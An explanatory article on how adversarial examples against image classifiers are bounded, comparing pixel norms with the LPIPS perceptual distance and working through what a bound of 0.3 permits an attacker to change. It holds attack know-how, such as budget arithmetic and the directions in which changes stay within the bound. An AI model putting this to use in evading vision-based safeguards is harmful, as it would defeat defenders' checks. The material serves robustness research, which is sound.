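# Perceptual-distance bounds for adversarial examples: what a bound such as 0.3 does and does not guarantee

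## What is a perceptual bound, and why use one instead of a pixel bound?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the classic case, an attacker changes some pixels in a photograph of a robin that an image classifier (a program that gives each picture a label, such as "robin" or "stop sign") had labeled correctly. The classifier then gives it a different label, even though the picture still shows a robin. Researchers usually limit how far the altered image may be from the original, because an attacker with no limit could replace the robin with a truck, and "truck" would then be the right label. A pixel bound limits the numerical change in the pixels, while a perceptual bound limits a distance that is meant to reflect how different two images look to people.

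In *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) show an image of a robin that the classifier VGG-19 labels correctly with 98.23% confidence. Their attack changes each colour value by at most 4 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. People cannot see the change, but VGG-19 now mislabels the image. The threat model is the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make, which here means any change that moves each colour value by at most 4/255 of the scale. That limit is the bound, written ε, which some papers call the budget.

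Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, write the general recipe as three conditions. For a classifier $F$, an original image $x$ of class $c$ and an altered image $\tilde{x}$:

$$F(x) = c, \qquad F(\tilde{x}) \neq c, \qquad D(x, \tilde{x}) \le \varepsilon$$

In an adversarial example, the classifier labels the original image correctly and the altered image incorrectly, and the two images are within ε of each other under some distance $D$. Pixel bounds and perceptual bounds use different distances for $D$.

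### What the pixel norms measure

A colour image is a list of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), which researchers often rescale to run from 0 to 1. To compare two images, subtract one list from the other and take a norm of the differences:

$$\|x - \tilde{x}\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |x_i - \tilde{x}_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 2$, this is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. As $p$ grows without limit, the formula approaches the L∞ norm, which is the largest single difference. A third measure, L0, counts how many pixels changed.

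Pixel bounds are appealing partly because they are convenient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy advocated the L∞ norm in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and presented an attack that suits it, the fast gradient sign method. For each colour value, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering it increases the classifier's error, then moves it by ε in that direction. The attack takes one step, and the result automatically satisfies the bound.

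Sliding a picture slightly sideways can produce a large pixel distance. Suppose a picture 224 pixels on a side has one sharp vertical edge between a black wall and a white sky, and the whole picture moves one pixel sideways. Along the edge, 224 pixels flip between black and white in all three colours, so the L∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, and the L2 distance is √672, or about 26. Changing every one of the original picture's 150,528 colour values by 4/255, the most the robin attack allows, gives an L∞ distance of only 0.016 and an L2 distance of about 6. The one-pixel slide therefore has about four times the L2 distance, even though it changes only the pixels along one edge. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a one-pixel shift is subtle to a person but, for most images, large under any of these norms.

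Flat colour produces the opposite error. In *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) added random noise of up to 15 steps to the green values of a small solid green patch, then added the same noise to the blue values instead. The noise is visible only in the first version, yet both versions are the same distance from the original under every pixel norm (this works out to about 0.7 in L2). Faint noise also shows in a clear sky, which has no texture to hide it.

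### The evidence against pixel bounds

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers developed these scattered observations into an argument against pixel bounds. An ideal bound would admit every image that looks like the original and exclude every image that does not. Sharif and colleagues set out to show that pixel bounds fail at both.

Existing attacks show that pixel bounds exclude some images that look nearly unchanged to a person. Engstrom and colleagues rotated and shifted 32-by-32-pixel images until a classifier labelled a dog "cat" and a horse "truck". A person sees nearly the same picture, but the L2 distance from the original is at least 15.83 (the maximum is 55.43) and the L∞ distance is at least 0.87. Defences built for pixel bounds failed against these attacks. Bhattad and colleagues altered colour and texture instead. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019),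 they showed online workers an original and an altered image for three seconds and asked which one was realistic. Workers picked the recoloured image 47.6% of the time and the retextured one 43.3%, where 50% would mean guessing. The test measured realism at a glance, so it doesn't show whether someone comparing the two pictures at leisure would notice the difference.

To test whether pixel bounds wrongly include some images, Sharif and colleagues ran a new experiment in which 399 people each chose labels for 25 thumbnails. Some groups saw unaltered images, some saw images altered to mislead a classifier, and some saw images altered by about the same distance but designed to mislead people too. The L0 images were handwritten digits, and the others were small colour photographs. The table gives the share of labels that people got right.

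| Norm and size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to mislead the classifier | Altered to mislead people as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The 3% is understandable, because a member of the team edited the digits by hand, and a few strokes can turn one digit into another. The other two rows depend on generous limits. Moving every colour value in a thumbnail this small by about 28 steps out of 255 gives an L2 distance of 6, and an L∞ distance of 0.1 allows changes of 25 steps, against 4 for the robin. Sharif and colleagues concede that lower limits might make it impossible to mislead people, but might also stop attacks on the classifier from succeeding. So a small enough pixel bound does keep changes invisible, but it also excludes the shifted edge, the rotated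 horse and many other changes that people would barely notice. A defender who trains only inside the bound has no protection against those.

No value of $p$ makes pixel distance match what people notice in every case. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* by having participants press an arrow key to strengthen a change until they could just notice it. One change affected 288 red values scattered over a photograph of a cat, and another affected 288 red values around the cat's eyes. When two changes move the same number of values by the same amount, they are equally far from the original for every $p$. Yet people noticed the scattered dots at a median strength of 62 steps and the eyes at 37. The study used three photographs and kept the data of 42 people, which is a small sample for estimating how vision works in general but enough for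 a counterexample.

The first attempts to fix pixel bounds still used a formula but changed what went into it. Zhao and colleagues replaced raw colour values with CIEDE2000, an international standard for perceptual colour distance that combines differences in lightness, colour strength and hue, with weights from large studies of human colour vision. They used it in place of the L2 norm in a well-known attack. At the longest search setting, the largest change to any colour value nearly doubled (from 8.45 to 15.57 steps) and the L2 distance rose by a third, while the perceptual colour distance fell by about 40%. That fall is expected, because the attack minimises this distance, and it does not establish what people would see. Zhao and colleagues expect little visible benefit where the changes are already small. CIEDE2000 also compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same place, so moving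 the black-and-white edge by one pixel still gives a large distance.

Structural similarity (SSIM), an older measure that compares brightness, contrast and local pattern, is also unreliable for some changes. Two identical images score 1, but Sharif and colleagues calculated a score of only 0.36 for the rotated horse and its original. A portrait with a different actor's face swapped in scored 0.95 against the original, while the original with some noise added scored 0.87.

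Pixel norms are still in use. Guo and colleagues describe them as the common constraint for attacks that edit pixels directly, and *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) concerns attacks under another pixel norm, the sum of absolute changes.

### The distance people perceive and its stand-in

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, defined the set of images they wanted before they chose a way to measure it. They posit a true perceptual distance, $d^*(x_1, x_2)$, which is how different two images appear to humans, and a visibility threshold, $\varepsilon^*$, below which people cannot tell the two apart. The perceptual threat model for an image $x$ then contains every altered image $\tilde{x}$ that the classifier gets wrong and that satisfies

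$$d^*(x, \tilde{x}) \le \varepsilon^*$$

The threshold may differ from one image to the next. That is a sensible allowance, given what a flat sky does to faint noise.

This definition is sound, but it can't be applied directly because nobody can calculate $d^*$. An attack that searches through many candidate images would need a person to judge each one. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore replace $d^*$ with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a distance $d$ that a computer can calculate by comparing a neural network's internal activations on the two images. In practice, a perceptual bound is the condition $d(x, \tilde{x}) \le \varepsilon$.

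An LPIPS bound makes two approximations. It uses LPIPS in place of human judgement, and one fixed ε in place of a threshold that may vary between images. Either approximation can fail without the other. For example, even if LPIPS ranked all changes to any given photograph exactly as people do, a single ε could be too loose for a photograph of the sky and too tight for one of a gravel path.

Researchers in 2019 also had some reason to doubt any distance computed from a neural network. Sen and colleagues had found that the L2 distance between activations in a classifier's last hidden layer matched their participants' perception less well than the better pixel norms did. For a photograph of a macaw, changes that people could only just notice had a median distance of 1.8 when they were scattered red dots and 13.6 when they came from an adversarial attack. LPIPS uses activations from several layers,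 so this result does not directly apply to it, but it does mean that distances calculated by a neural network still need testing against human perception.

Laidlaw and colleagues hoped to defend against many kinds of attack at once. A classifier trained to withstand L∞ attacks often fails on spatial ones, and training against several kinds together tends to weaken the protection against each. They describe the usual narrow threat models as near subsets of the perceptual one, since most of the changes these allow are hard to see. If that is right, a defence that covers the perceptual threat model also covers the narrower ones, including kinds of attack not yet invented.

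### Unseen, class-keeping and small

Discussions of bounds tend to conflate three aims. An attacker may want a change that nobody sees, or one that keeps the true class, so that people still call a picture of a banana a banana. A researcher may want a change that is small under some metric, because metrics are easy to calculate.

An adversarial patch can be plainly visible without changing what people recognize in an image. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes printable stickers that make a classifier output a class of the attacker's choice when they appear anywhere in view. In the example that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reproduces, a classifier labels a banana as a toaster when such a sticker is beside it, although people would still recognize the banana. Because the patches are visible, Laidlaw and colleagues exclude them from the perceptual threat model. They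 place them in the unrestricted threat model, which includes any image that a classifier assigns to one class and people to another.

That broader idea comes from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), which proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image that a panel of human judges unanimously agreed showed a bird or a bicycle. Without a bound, an image need not be close to a labelled original, so people must look at every image to establish its true class. *SCOOTER* (2025) narrows the term "unrestricted" to images that keep their label and do not look modified to a viewer who sees them alone. The banana's sticker fails that test, but a recoloured bird might pass it and still look plainly different beside the original.

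A small distance under a metric matters only as a means to one of the other aims. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow treats norms as a way to reuse labels. If the altered image is close enough to the original, the researcher can give it the original's label without asking anyone to label it. The choice of norm matters even for this purpose. In his example with handwritten digits, L0, L1 and L2 all place a digit of another class nearer to the original than a noisy copy of the same digit.

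Researchers also disagree about whether attackers need to go unnoticed, which matters for perceptual bounds as much as for pixel bounds. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need their changes to be indistinguishable, and found no compelling case. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match past an automatic filter can crop the video or film it off a television, because viewers will tolerate that. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Sharif and colleagues give the usual reply, that a person who notices an attack can often stop it, as when airport staff detain a traveller in disguise. Gilmer and colleagues agree that a subtler attack is easier to deny and may run longer before anyone catches it, but they treat subtlety as an advantage that an attacker can do without. A classifier that withstood every imperceptible change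 could still fail on a visible sticker or a cropped video.

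## How is the perceptual distance calculated?

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS, which measures the distance between two images by comparing their activations in a neural network trained to classify images. Activations are the grids of numbers that the network's layers produce. In AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new grid. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger patterns.

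### From two images to one number

Laidlaw and colleagues calculate LPA's version of the distance as follows. The grid sizes are for AlexNet and a 224×224-pixel image.

1. Run both images through the same network and record the activations at chosen layers. In AlexNet these are the outputs of the first five ReLUs (a ReLU replaces every negative number with zero). The first output is a grid of 55 by 55 positions with 64 numbers, or channels, at each position. The last three are grids of 13 by 13 positions with 384, 256 and 256 channels.
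2. At each position, treat the channels as a vector and scale it to length one. Only the relative strengths of the channels survive this step.
3. Divide each layer's numbers by the square root of its area (width times height in positions). Without this step, the first layer's 3,025 positions would swamp the last layer's 169.
4. Join the layers into one long vector, $\phi(x)$, which has about 485,000 entries at this image size.
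5. Take the L2 norm of the difference between the two images' vectors.

Suppose a network has one layer with four positions and two channels, and an edit changes the activations at only one position, from (3, 4) to (4, 3). Scaling each vector to length one gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The squared differences add up to 0.08. Dividing by the layer's area of 4 gives 0.02, and the distance is the square root of that, about 0.14. If the same change occurred at all four positions, the distance would be about 0.28.

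### Two formulas under one name

Write $\hat{y}^l_{hw}$ for the scaled channel vector of the original image at layer $l$ and position $(h, w)$, $\tilde{y}^l_{hw}$ for that of the altered image, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ for the layer's height and width. The version that LPA uses, unsquared LPIPS, is

$$d(x, \tilde{x}) = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(\tilde{x}) \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \lVert \hat{y}^l_{hw} - \tilde{y}^l_{hw} \rVert_2^2}$$

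Standard LPIPS, the version that Zhang and colleagues published and most papers report, is

$$d_{\text{std}}(x, \tilde{x}) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \lVert w_l \odot (\hat{y}^l_{hw} - \tilde{y}^l_{hw}) \rVert_2^2$$

The standard formula has no square root and multiplies each channel's difference by a weight. Zhang and colleagues fitted these weights to human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues left them out because LPIPS had matched human vision well without them, and because omitting them meant they didn't need to collect human judgements.

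If every weight were 1, the standard distance would be the square of the unsquared one. An unsquared distance of 0.3 would become 0.09, and a standard distance of 0.3 would correspond to an unsquared one of about 0.55. Squaring the bounds that Laidlaw and colleagues used in their human study, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, would give 0.0625, 0.25 and 1.

Squaring alone would not prevent conversion between the two versions, since the images within an unsquared 0.3 of the original are exactly those within 0.09 after squaring. The weights, however, make it impossible to convert one distance into the other without the images. AlexNet has 1,152 weights, one per channel, and about half are zero, including 79.7% of those in the first layer and 27.7% in the fifth. Two edits can therefore be equally far from the original in unsquared LPIPS but have very different standard distances, depending on which channels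 they disturb. In the toy example, weights of 0.5 and 0 would give the single-position edit a standard distance of 0.0025, compared with 0.14 in unsquared LPIPS.

"An LPIPS of 0.3" in a paper may refer to either version. On the official software's PyPI page, *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, the developers ask anyone who publishes LPIPS results to specify which version they used. The software uses AlexNet and learned weights by default, but one setting weights all the features equally. Going by the formulas, the square root of the result under that setting would equal the unsquared distance if the network, layers and image preparation also matched.

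The text of the 2018 paper describes averaging over the layers, but its equation sums over them. With AlexNet's five layers, the sum gives a squared distance five times as large as the average. Both formulas above use the sum, as in the equation.

### The network, the layers and the image size

The distance depends on the backbone, the network that supplies the activations. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 (a deeper and more recent classifier than AlexNet) trained on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They found that AlexNet distances tended to be about twice those from ResNet-50, so they set a bound of 0.5 when measuring with AlexNet and 0.25 when measuring with the ResNet-50.

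The ratio is not always two, however. On CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller photographs, the same team measured one collection of adversarial examples with two networks. The average distance was 1.13 with AlexNet and 0.88 with a ResNet-50 trained on perceptual attacks, a ratio of about 1.3. An unsquared bound of 0.3 therefore means little unless the author states the backbone and the data.

The choice of layers also affects the distance. Laidlaw and colleagues use five sets of activations each from AlexNet and VGG-16, but only four from ResNet-50, taken from the outputs of four blocks of layers. Because the formula sums over layers, adding one can only raise the distance or leave it unchanged. After a ReLU no activation is negative, so two scaled vectors can be at most 90 degrees apart, and their squared difference is at most 2. The unsquared distance is therefore at most √10, or about 3.16,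 with five layers and √8, or about 2.83, with four. These maximums differ too little to explain a factor of two between networks, so most of that difference must come from how strongly each network's activations respond to the same edit.

Training also changes the activations, even when the architecture stays the same. Laidlaw and colleagues call an attack self-bounded when it measures distance with the classifier under attack, and externally bounded when it uses a separate network. In self-bounded training, the distance changes as the classifier learns, so an image inside the bound at one point in training may be outside it later. For evaluation they always use AlexNet, so that the distance is measured the same way for every classifier.

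A better classifier does not necessarily make a better backbone. Zhang and colleagues compared networks trained in different ways and found that those better at classification also tended to match human judgements better (a correlation of 0.64). However, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later work by Kumar and colleagues in which better classifiers can match human judgements less well. Replacing AlexNet with a stronger modern classifier would therefore change the meaning of every bound without necessarily matching human vision more closely.

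Image size also affects the distance. A larger image does not automatically get a larger distance, because the formula averages over positions. But AlexNet's first filters each cover 11 by 11 pixels whatever the image size, which is about a sixth of the width of a 64-pixel image and a twentieth of the width of a 224-pixel one. Enlarging a photograph therefore changes which details produce which activations.

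Averaging also dilutes local changes. A sticker 32 pixels on a side covers a quarter of a 64-pixel image but only 2% of a 224-pixel one, and its contribution to the squared distance shrinks roughly in proportion. Zhang and colleagues tested five image sizes, with the shorter side running from 128 to 512 pixels, on an older set of distorted photographs. They reported how well the rankings agreed with people's, so their results don't show how much the distance itself changes with image size.

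Implementations also differ in their input requirements. The official package is designed for colour values between −1 and 1, so someone who supplies values from 0 to 1 is measuring the distance between a different pair of images. In another implementation, the minimum image size depends on the backbone, according to Lightning AI's documentation, *Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS)*.

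### Adding distances, and a distance of zero

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, which means the direct route from A to C is never longer than the route through B. Unsquared LPIPS also obeys it because $\phi$ maps each image to a point in a high-dimensional Euclidean space, and LPIPS is the straight-line distance between two such points.

Squaring breaks this. Take the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line. The squared distance from 0 to 1 is 1, and so is the squared distance from 1 to 2, but from 0 to 2 it is 4, which is more than 1 + 1. The same thing happens with the vectors of length one that LPIPS compares. *JLD* (2026), which proposes a different perceptual distance, uses the identity

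$$1 - \cos(a, b) = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert a - b \rVert_2^2$$

to show that three such vectors at angles of 0, θ and 2θ always violate the inequality when θ is between 0 and 90 degrees. With θ at 45 degrees, each short step has a squared distance of about 0.59, and the whole journey has a squared distance of 2.

*Smoothing the Disentangled Latent Style Space for Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2021) raises this objection to standard LPIPS. To get a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, it refits the weights using a formula without the squaring and calls the result LPIPS\*. A simpler repair is to take the square root of the standard distance. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, treat standard LPIPS as the squared norm of the difference between two weighted feature vectors, and on that reading its square root is the ordinary straight-line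 distance between them.

This matters when someone combines bounds. If two altered images are each within an unsquared distance of 0.3 from the same original, they are at most 0.6 from each other. If they are each within a standard distance of 0.3, they are only guaranteed to be within 1.2 of each other, not 0.6, because the square roots add (√0.3 + √0.3) and the sum must then be squared. Both limits follow from the formulas and hold for any images.

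Neither version guarantees that two images at distance zero are identical. Scaling activations to length one discards information, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). ReLUs discard more, since −1 and −5 both become zero. *Learning Similarity Metrics for Numerical Simulations* (2020), which builds a distance on the LPIPS pattern, calls such a measure a pseudometric, meaning that identical inputs must have distance zero but different inputs may have it too. The zero weights in the standard version add more ways for different images to have distance zero. Experiments are needed to determine whether an attacker can find visibly different images that are close in LPIPS.

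### How Zhang and colleagues tested it

Zhang and colleagues needed human judgements to fit the weights and to check whether the distance matched what people see, so they collected about 484,000 judgements in a dataset called BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity). Online workers saw a 64×64-pixel patch of a photograph and two distorted copies, and chose the copy closer to the original. Each choice took about three seconds.

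Some of the damage was conventional, such as blur, noise, colour shifts, warping and JPEG compression, and some came from 96 small neural networks that the team had trained to produce typical artefacts. A separate part of the test used the output of real software for enlarging images, colouring them, sharpening video and generating in-between frames. None of the damage came from an attacker trying to fool a classifier, with or without keeping LPIPS low.

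To fit the weights, the team used a small extra network to convert each pair of distances into a predicted choice, and adjusted the weights until the predictions matched the workers' choices as closely as possible. They reset any negative weight to zero, because a larger difference in one channel should not reduce the distance between two patches.

The score on each example is the share of people whose choice the distance matches. If four out of five people choose the left copy, a distance that also favours the left copy scores 80%. A typical person has a lower expected score, 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, because people sometimes side with the minority. A distance could therefore, in principle, score higher than the human row in the table.

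| Measure | Artificial damage | Real software | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 pixel distance | 68.9% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 69.7% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| Network with random weights | 70.6% | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| AlexNet, all channels equal | 76.8% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| AlexNet, learned channel weights | 78.7% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| AlexNet, whole network retrained | 80.6% | 64.3% | 69.7% |
| People | 82.6% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

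The row that weights all channels equally is the relevant one for LPA. Squaring never changes which of two copies is closer, so this score also applies to unsquared LPIPS. It covers slightly more than half of the gap between the scores of L2 pixel distance and people. The learned weights add less than one point, which supports the decision by Laidlaw and colleagues to omit them.

Retraining the whole network on the judgements raised its score on artificial damage almost to the human level, but its score on the output of real software fell below that of the untouched AlexNet. The improvement was limited to the kinds of damage in the training data, so it is hard to assume that a good score on blur and compression carries over to adversarial changes.

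Zhang and colleagues chose small patches because they wanted people to judge low-level appearance without being swayed by what the picture showed, and because the range of possible full-size images is too large to cover well with human judgements. The test therefore provides little evidence about changes to a whole photograph that a viewer would notice because of their meaning, such as a different expression on a face.

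The test also compares only two copies of the same original, so it can't establish whether a distance of 0.3 is equally visible on every photograph. A second experiment comes closer to answering that. Workers saw an original patch for one second, a blank for a quarter of a second, and a second patch for one second, then said whether the two patches were the same. The team collected three answers for each of 9,600 damaged pairs, and people called 27.9% of the damaged pairs "same". They called only 70.4% of the control pairs "same", although 80% of those were identical, so the answers contain some noise.

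A good distance measure should assign smaller distances to pairs that people confuse than to pairs they can tell apart. Measures that did well on this task also tended to do well on the first one (a correlation of 0.93), which suggests that the choices in the first experiment reflected more than personal taste. But Zhang and colleagues used the answers only to rank the measures. They did not derive a distance below which people stop noticing a change, so their data do not show that 0.3, or any other value, is the right bound for either version of LPIPS.

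## What does a bound of 0.3 allow an attacker to change?

In unsquared LPIPS with AlexNet, a bound of 0.3 lets an attacker move the network's activations by up to about a tenth of the largest possible distance. The attacker can change the whole picture faintly or a small part of it drastically, and no single pixel has its own limit. In standard LPIPS, 0.3 is a different limit, probably a much looser one.

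### Where the number comes from

Laidlaw and colleagues, who introduced LPA, did not use 0.3 as a bound. Their human study used 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which they called small, medium and large. They attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers at 0.5 and, in the 2020 preprint, ImageNet-100 classifiers at 1. These distances are all unsquared and measured with AlexNet. For training, they set the bound at 0.5 when they measured distance with the classifier itself and at 1 when they used AlexNet, and they tried 0.4 and 0.7 in side experiments. The origin of 0.3 as a bound for LPA is unconfirmed.

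A stated bound is also less strict in training than in testing. LPA's last step moves any image outside the bound back inside it, but the fast variant used for training skips this step to save time. Laidlaw and colleagues found that training at 0.4 without the step gave results close to training at 0.5 with it. Training at a bound of 0.3 may therefore include images somewhat further than 0.3 from their originals.

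Later researchers mostly kept the original values. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) trains classifiers at 0.5 and 1 and attacks them at 0.5, again with AlexNet. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that three of the same researchers helped to build, does include a bound of 0.3. It tests 16 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. One of the nine combines LPA with PPGD, the other attack by Laidlaw and colleagues, and counts as successful on an image if either one succeeds. Its bounds run from 0.025 to 0.5 in steps of 0.025. The distance comes from AlexNet and is presumably unsquared, since both attacks were designed for that version.

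For each test image, the benchmark does a binary search for the smallest bound at which the classifier fails. Accuracy at 0.3 is the share of images that the classifier still gets right at that bound. The search saves a lot of computing, but it assumes that an attack that works at 0.25 would also work at 0.3. This would be true of a perfect attack, because every image within 0.25 of the original is also within 0.3. A real attack can fail at the larger bound, so a separate run at 0.3 might give a slightly different accuracy.

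Readers can learn almost nothing about a bound of 0.3 in particular from the benchmark's two headline scores. For each attack at each strength, Dai and colleagues divide a classifier's accuracy by the accuracy of a ResNet-18 (a fairly small classifier) trained against that same attack. One score is the average of 181 of these ratios, 180 for the attacks and one for unaltered images. The result at an LPIPS bound of 0.3 therefore counts for about 0.6% of that score. The other score is the lowest of the ratios, which can come from any attack at any strength.

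Testing at 20 strengths can still reveal failures that testing at one would miss. Dai and colleagues point out that a classifier trained against L2 changes of up to 0.50 may be given an image changed by 0.51, and its accuracy should not collapse when that happens. Similarly, a classifier that does well at an LPIPS distance of 0.3 might fail at 0.325.

The same benchmark also uses 0.3 as the largest brightness change that visitors can look up on its website, and as one of the strengths of an elastic attack, which warps the picture smoothly. Someone who mistook 0.3 for an L∞ bound would think that every colour value could change by up to 76 steps out of 255, compared with 4 in the robin attack.

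A perfect attack would succeed on at least as many images at 0.3 as at 0.25, and on no more than at 0.5. Estimating a more exact figure from results at those two bounds requires an assumption about what happens between them. Linear interpolation gives different answers depending on whether the distances are squared, because 0.3 is 20% of the way from 0.25 to 0.5, while its square, 0.09, is about 15% of the way from 0.0625 to 0.25.

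### How much change fits inside the bound

The squared distance is the sum of five numbers, one for each AlexNet layer, and each number is the average squared change per position in that layer. A bound of 0.3 limits this sum to 0.09, which an attacker can divide among the layers.

The squared difference at any one position is at most 2, which happens when the altered image activates only channels that were inactive in the original. Changing every position in all five layers this way would give a squared distance of 10. A bound of 0.3 allows a squared distance of 0.09, which is 0.9% of that maximum.

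Suppose the attacker spends the same amount, 0.018, in each layer. One option is to turn every activation vector by the same small angle θ. For two vectors of length one, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so

$$2 - 2\cos\theta = \frac{0.09}{5} = 0.018, \qquad \cos\theta = 0.991, \qquad \theta \approx 7.7^\circ$$

The other extreme is to leave most positions alone and change a fraction $p$ of them completely, at a cost of 2 each:

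$$2p = 0.018, \qquad p = 0.9\%$$

In the first layer, 0.9% is about 27 of the 3,025 positions, and in each of the last three layers it is between one and two of the 169. A square covering 0.9% of the picture would be about 21 pixels on a side in a 224×224 image, or about 3 pixels in a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image.

The table repeats the calculation for other bounds. The row for standard LPIPS assumes that every weight is 1, which is not true of the published version.

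| AlexNet bound | Squared budget | Same turn everywhere | Positions changed completely | Square of that area in a 224-pixel image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsquared 0.25 | 0.0625 | 6.4° | 0.6% | 18 pixels on a side |
| Unsquared 0.3 | 0.09 | 7.7° | 0.9% | 21 pixels |
| Unsquared 0.5 | 0.25 | 12.8° | 2.5% | 35 pixels |
| Standard 0.3, all weights 1 | 0.3 | 14.1° | 3.0% | 39 pixels |
| Unsquared 1 | 1 | 25.8° | 10% | 71 pixels |

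A sticker the size of one of these squares would not necessarily stay within the bound, because the calculation assumes that changing a patch of pixels affects only the matching patch of each layer. Every position in a later layer depends on a wide region of the picture, called its receptive field. Based on the sizes and spacing of AlexNet's filters, this region is 11 pixels wide in the first layer, 51 in the second and 163 in the fifth. A single pixel in the middle of the picture can therefore affect about 100 of the 169 positions in the fifth layer, and a square 21 pixels wide can affect about 130.

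Most of those positions also respond to much of the image outside the square, so their activations change only partly. Even so, the spread gives a strongly contrasting sticker a larger distance than the simple sum suggests, and such a sticker would usually have to be smaller than 21 pixels to stay within the bound. A sticker that resembles what it covers could be larger, because each position would then add much less than 2 to the sum.

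The attacker also doesn't have to spread the change evenly across layers, though they can't set each layer independently, because AlexNet calculates each one from the layer before. If only one layer changed, the full 0.09 would be enough to turn every vector in it by about 17 degrees or to change 4.5% of its positions completely. An attacker can search for pixel changes that barely affect AlexNet's activations but still alter the classifier's answer. When the classifier is a different network, as in the main tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, these changes may exploit details that the classifier responds to strongly and AlexNet does not.

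### Why no single pixel has a limit

An L∞ bound of 4/255 guarantees that every colour value in the altered image is within 4 steps of the original, but an LPIPS bound of 0.3 does not guarantee this for any colour value.

The activations change gradually as the pixels change, so for any LPIPS bound above zero, a small enough pixel change will stay within it, but that change may have to be tiny. *R-LPIPS* (2023), which proposes a version of the distance that is harder to manipulate, reports a search for pixel changes that increase ordinary LPIPS while moving no colour value by more than 0.05, or about 13 steps. On ImageNet-100 photographs, LPIPS gave large distances for images that still showed the same thing, so a modest pixel bound does not guarantee a small LPIPS distance.

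Scaling the activation vectors to length one can contribute to this. For example, the vectors (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) are almost identical, but scaling turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are as far apart as two non-negative vectors of length one can be.

A small change in the activations, by contrast, sets no limit on the change in the pixels. For small edits, Laidlaw and colleagues approximate the distance as $\lVert J\delta \rVert_2$. Here $\delta$ is the list of pixel changes, and $J$, the Jacobian, is a table of how strongly each activation responds to each pixel. Imagine an image with two grey pixels whose values run from 0 to 1. Suppose one activation responds only to the first pixel, with strength 10, and another responds only to the second, with strength 0.1. The bound then becomes

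$$\sqrt{(10\,\delta_1)^2 + (0.1\,\delta_2)^2} \le 0.3$$

If the attacker changes only the first pixel, its value can move by up to 0.03, or about 8 steps out of 255. If the attacker changes only the second, the formula allows a move of up to 3. That is three times the range from black to white, so only the colour scale limits the change.

A real photograph has 150,528 colour values, the activations respond to combinations of them, and the approximation breaks down for large edits. Even so, the allowed region tends to be narrow in the directions that AlexNet responds to strongly and long in the directions that it barely responds to. Those directions depend on the photograph, so a bound of 0.3 permits different pixel changes on different photographs. An L∞ bound permits the same range of changes on every photograph, except where colour values are near the ends of their scale.

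Changing a photograph's contrast is an example that affects the whole picture. Suppose AlexNet had no biases, the fixed constants that each layer adds to its sums, and that the software first subtracted the average colour from every image, as is common. Halving the contrast around that average would then halve every activation, and scaling the vectors to length one would cancel the change, so the LPIPS distance would be zero. But if the average were mid-grey, every white pixel would have moved by a quarter of the colour scale, or about 64 steps. The real AlexNet has biases, so the cancellation is incomplete and the distance depends on the photograph.

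A change to a single pixel also gets diluted. In AlexNet's first layer, the filters are 11 pixels wide and 4 pixels apart, so one pixel can affect at most 9 of the 3,025 positions. Even if all nine changed completely, they would add only 0.006 to the squared distance, of the 0.09 that a bound of 0.3 allows. The pixel can affect many more positions in the later layers, but it is a tiny part of the input to each. Turning one pixel from black to white could therefore easily fit within an LPIPS bound of 0.3, even though its L∞ distance is 1, the largest possible. The calculation covers only the first layer, so it doesn't prove that the change always fits.

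A defender who needs every pixel to stay close to its original value must therefore impose a pixel bound as well.

### The same number on two scales

Measured distances for familiar changes help show how loose a bound of 0.3 is. RAID, a collection of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, gives mean standard LPIPS distances for attacks at three L∞ bounds. A 2026 study of attacks on vision-language models, which process images and text together, gives standard LPIPS distances for two harmless edits and for its own attack.

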